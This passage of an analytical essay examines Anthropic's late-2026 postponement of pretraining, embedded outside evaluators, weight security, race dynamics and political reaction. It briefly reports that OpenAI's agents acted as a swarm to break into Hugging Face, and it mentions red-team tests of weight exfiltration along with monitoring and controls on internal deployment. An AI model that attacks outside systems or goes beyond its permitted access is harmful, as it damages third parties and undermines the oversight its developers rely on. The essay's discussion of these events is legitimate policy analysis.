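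METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of this arrangement, though it examined a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, benchmarks, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

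Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, to say whether its findings depended on them, and to disagree with Anthropic in public, as it did over the research threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

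People with this kind of access could probably confirm the delay. Training-compute records might show when the run began, and interviews could establish when staff had expected it to begin. METR may have come across the answer, but its published question was about the speed of research. Neither Anthropic nor METR has announced a check of the delayed run.

The delay is too short to detect in METR's published benchmark results, even if it mattered to the business. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the delay had eliminated five weeks of progress in a year, the estimate without it would have been 1.9 × 52/47, or about 2.1, which is well inside that interval.

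OpenAI's evaluators would be less able to check a similar claim. The company signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they did not get the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

Confirming that the safeguards work is a separate job that would take different skills. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. One repeatable test of weight security could be to hire specialists to try to copy a file of fake weights out of a training cluster, first from outside and then with an ordinary employee's account. They could try again after each major change to the network. Anthropic could publish how far they got without revealing the flaws they used.

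No such result is public for the cluster used in the delayed run. The lack of a known theft is weaker evidence, because a skilled spy would try to copy the weights unnoticed.

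## The postponement announced on 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The announcement came in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also proposed new laws for AI developers. It gave rough dates, unlike the account in the prospectus.

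### The terms of the delay

In a passage that StanislavKrym quoted on LessWrong, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had "at that time". The company therefore delayed the run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve both. Amodei added that the decision was not prompted by an incident or by a credible concern that one had occurred. CyberScoop quoted him as saying that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

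In recent months, Nolan reported, the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models efficiently). It was still moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, when Amodei announced their transfer. Researchers had joined the security effort temporarily in spring, but the dozens who moved more recently will stay in their new jobs indefinitely, which could slow Anthropic's progress long after pretraining starts.

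Anthropic's other research and development continues, and Rojas noted that customers can still use all the current Claude models. StanislavKrym's title, "Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks", is too broad because Amodei mentioned only the next model, and Anthropic trains many at once.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead over China. It is much less substantial as time for safety research. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is about 12% of one year.

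### How the delay fits Amodei's proposals

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group. He feared that a more capable swarm could do the same across the whole internet. He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to act alone only on the evaluators. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

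In the November essay, Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. The last is closest to what Anthropic has done. According to CyberScoop, Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power companies can use for AI research or blocking the training and deployment of new models until their safeguards catch up. He prefers the second because it gives developers a reason to build safer technology.

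Anthropic has in effect applied the second option to itself, by deciding that its protections were too weak for the next model and delaying its training. The important difference is that under the proposed law a federal centre could decide when training starts, while Anthropic can begin in January if its own executives are satisfied.

Amodei wants a speed limit under which developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

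### A late start, not a late release

Several outlets reported the postponement as a delayed release. The mistake is understandable because Amodei announced delays to releases and to internal use in the same essay. Eadicicco (2026) correctly reported in the CNN story *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, but that pause was separate from the postponement.

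| What Anthropic held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining for the next model | To improve weight security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough | Until they improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Not stated |
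| Use of each new frontier-advancing model in research to improve later ones | A first step towards a speed limit | 14 days, as an experiment |

CyberScoop combined the first three rows, reporting that Anthropic was delaying its latest model's public release and limiting employees' use of it, and that this gave researchers six more weeks. In the article's quotations, Amodei describes the release pause and the restricted internal use but doesn't mention six weeks.

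The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), had a different problem. It could make a customer expect a new Claude in January. If the schedule holds, training will only start then, from random weights, and the model's release will probably be months away.

The release pause may already be reducing Anthropic's revenue, because it affects models the company could otherwise sell, whereas the pretraining delay can't have reduced sales yet.

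### One delay or two

Anthropic does not appear to have said whether this is the same delay it disclosed in October, and no reporter seems to have asked. Nolan, who had covered the prospectus's risk factors for Fortune, did not connect the two, and neither did Lotz for Axios or the Associated Press in the story that ABC News ran.

The two descriptions are very similar. Both concern pretraining for a new frontier model, both give weight security as a reason, and a six-week delay fits "more than a month". The timing could also fit. The run was originally due to start in November, between six days and five weeks after Anthropic filed the prospectus. That would have been a sensible point at which to check the defences and decide they weren't ready.

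The main objection is that both Radar Digital and EconoTimes reported the October delay in the past tense. Read literally, "delayed for more than a month" describes a wait that had already happened, but on 26 October a run planned for November was not yet late. The tense is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had "delayed" its next model when at least a month of that delay was still to come.

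The reasons also differ slightly. Amodei gave alignment as a second purpose, while press accounts of the prospectus mention only weights and intellectual property. Lawyers writing about theft might have left out alignment as unrelated, but EconoTimes reported the delay together with a broader warning about safety measures, where alignment would have fitted. The difference in reasons therefore slightly favours two delays. The company-wide security effort in spring also favours two, since it could explain an earlier delay of about the right length.

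Amodei's silence suggests the opposite. In the paragraph StanislavKrym quoted, he presented the postponement as a real sacrifice but did not mention having made a similar one before. A previous delay to pretraining would have strengthened his case, and he had no need to keep it secret because Anthropic had already disclosed it.

Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November. If the company had already decided on the postponement by then, and it was a second delay, investors would have read about the old delay without learning that another was coming. Careful lawyers would have worried that this was misleading under securities law. They would not have worried if the passage already covered the November run, or if Anthropic made the decision after 18 November. Amodei's "recently" fits a decision before or after that date. His phrase "at that time" suggests that the decision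 was at least a little while ago, but that could still mean less than two weeks earlier.

The draft prospectus from June could show whether there were one or two delays. If it already includes the delay disclosed in October, there were almost certainly two, because Anthropic would hardly have described a November run five months in advance. If it doesn't, there could have been either one or two. A direct answer from Anthropic would be simpler. Until the question is resolved, adding the two reported delays together risks counting one event twice.

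### Whether Anthropic would slow down alone

Mowshowitz concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. If the postponement announced on 30 November was the delay disclosed in the filing he was reviewing, Anthropic had already decided to hold up its next model when he wrote that. His judgement would then have been too strong, though only one example would show it. The November protests also could not have caused the delay in that case, but they may have affected how Amodei presented it.

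Two delays would be better evidence against him than one, which could be a response to an unusual gap in Anthropic's defences. They would total more than ten weeks and suggest that Anthropic checks its security before large runs and is willing to wait when it finds a problem. However, a separate postponement that Anthropic decided on in November would also be easier to explain as a response to outside pressure.

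Either way, Anthropic postponed a training run without first getting its competitors to do the same. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had also paused training in 2026, in response to its models breaking into Hugging Face. Amodei said that Anthropic, by contrast, was acting before an incident.

Starting pretraining late may not slow Anthropic's overall progress much, because it could make up much of the difference by improving its later training or getting more help from its existing models. To show that its overall progress had slowed, Anthropic would need evidence about its capabilities over many months, which its embedded evaluators might be able to provide. Amodei, who still rejects a general pause, wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

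RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, explained why a company might refuse to stop alone even if it thinks the danger is great. Suppose that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If q is the probability that Anthropic gets there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is

G = 0.8q + 0.6(1 − q)

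If Anthropic stays in the race and has a 40% chance of being first, G is 68%. Stopping makes q zero and lowers G to 60%, so on these assumptions everyone is less safe if Anthropic alone stops.

Suppose a delay lowers Anthropic's chance of being first from 40% to 35%. Under the formula, the delay is still worthwhile if it raises the chance that Anthropic's own AI goes well from 80% to more than about 83%. A company can therefore consistently refuse to stop and still choose to wait six weeks. The formula also leaves out the benefit of making theft harder.

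RogerDearnaley's argument is weakest in treating the 60% as fixed, because Anthropic's presence in the race may make its competitors hurry and take more risks. If they would have a 70% chance of success without that pressure, stopping gives 70% and racing only 68%, so the conclusion reverses. Mowshowitz (2026) makes essentially this objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic induces others both to race towards superintelligence and to copy its safety practices, which he calls "still woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but argues that it also gives Anthropic more power to improve how others behave.

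Neither can measure these effects. A six-week delay is a real loss on Amodei's view and a small correction on Mowshowitz's, and the date pretraining begins won't show which view is right.

### Support, suspicion and "regulatory capture"

Most commenters on StanislavKrym's post gave Anthropic some credit. RogerDearnaley stressed that the company was moving researchers as well as delaying a run, though he also thought better weight security was long overdue. Afterimage doubted that Amodei would announce a mostly fake pause, because he would lose trust for a very minor gain unless superintelligence was only months away. Heather A. Cam, however, noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new US Congress took its seats, and worried that this was a "fake out". A more innocent explanation for the timing is that someone proposing a law would naturally publish it before the legislators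 who might pass it take office.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to prove that their safety measures work before building smarter systems. These calls make Anthropic look less isolated, although a company gives up much less by calling for a rule than by delaying a run before the rule exists.

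Conservatives were less welcoming. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote for National Review that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". AIAIAI.FYI, citing Axios, reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out smaller competitors.

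Sacks had been suspicious for some time. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, which set off much of that autumn's debate about AI reform. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

His charge has some merit when applied to the legislation. Large companies can bear audits and waiting periods more easily than new ones can, and a company that has already chosen to wait would benefit from a law that makes its competitors wait too. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect AI companies from being sued. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic harshly, strongly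 agreed with Amodei on both.

The charge also has little to do with the postponement. Anthropic delayed its own run, at its own expense, and no competitor has to do the same. At most, Sacks could argue that the delay was meant to make the company look sincere about the proposed law. Amodei did say the company's voluntary actions demonstrated its belief in the principles, but people usually find a proposal more convincing when its author has already started to follow it.

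### Eleven days after trading began

Lotz pointed out that the essay came less than two weeks after the stock market debut, and Nolan called the postponement Anthropic's first major public decision about a model since then. A cynic could say the company waited until it had collected $81 billion from investors to tell them its next model would be late.

Whether that is fair depends on the unresolved question of whether there was one delay or two. If there was one, investors had been able to read about it in the prospectus since October, and Amodei only added details. If there were two, it depends on whether Anthropic decided on the second before or after it sold the shares. The legal limits on publicity during an offering partly excuse silence, but they hadn't stopped Amodei from publishing his September essay while the SEC was reviewing the company's draft.

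The timing might equally have been a response to critics. Days before the debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them.

Investors didn't seem to mind the news. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. The closing price was 28% above the offering price. This is evidence against the prediction that shareholders would punish Anthropic for being "too safe", but it doesn't prove that they liked the delay.

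Nolan reported that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may have bought the shares that day because the rumours made Anthropic's models sound more powerful. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

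The discovery could also help explain the postponement, because a model that can find such weaknesses is unusually valuable to a spy. This doesn't contradict Amodei's account, since the discovery was not a safety or security incident. Before the joint statement, RogerDearnaley had similarly argued that cryptographic results strengthened the case for keeping model weights out of Chinese hands. Anthropic has not said whether it knew about the weaknesses when it decided to delay the run.
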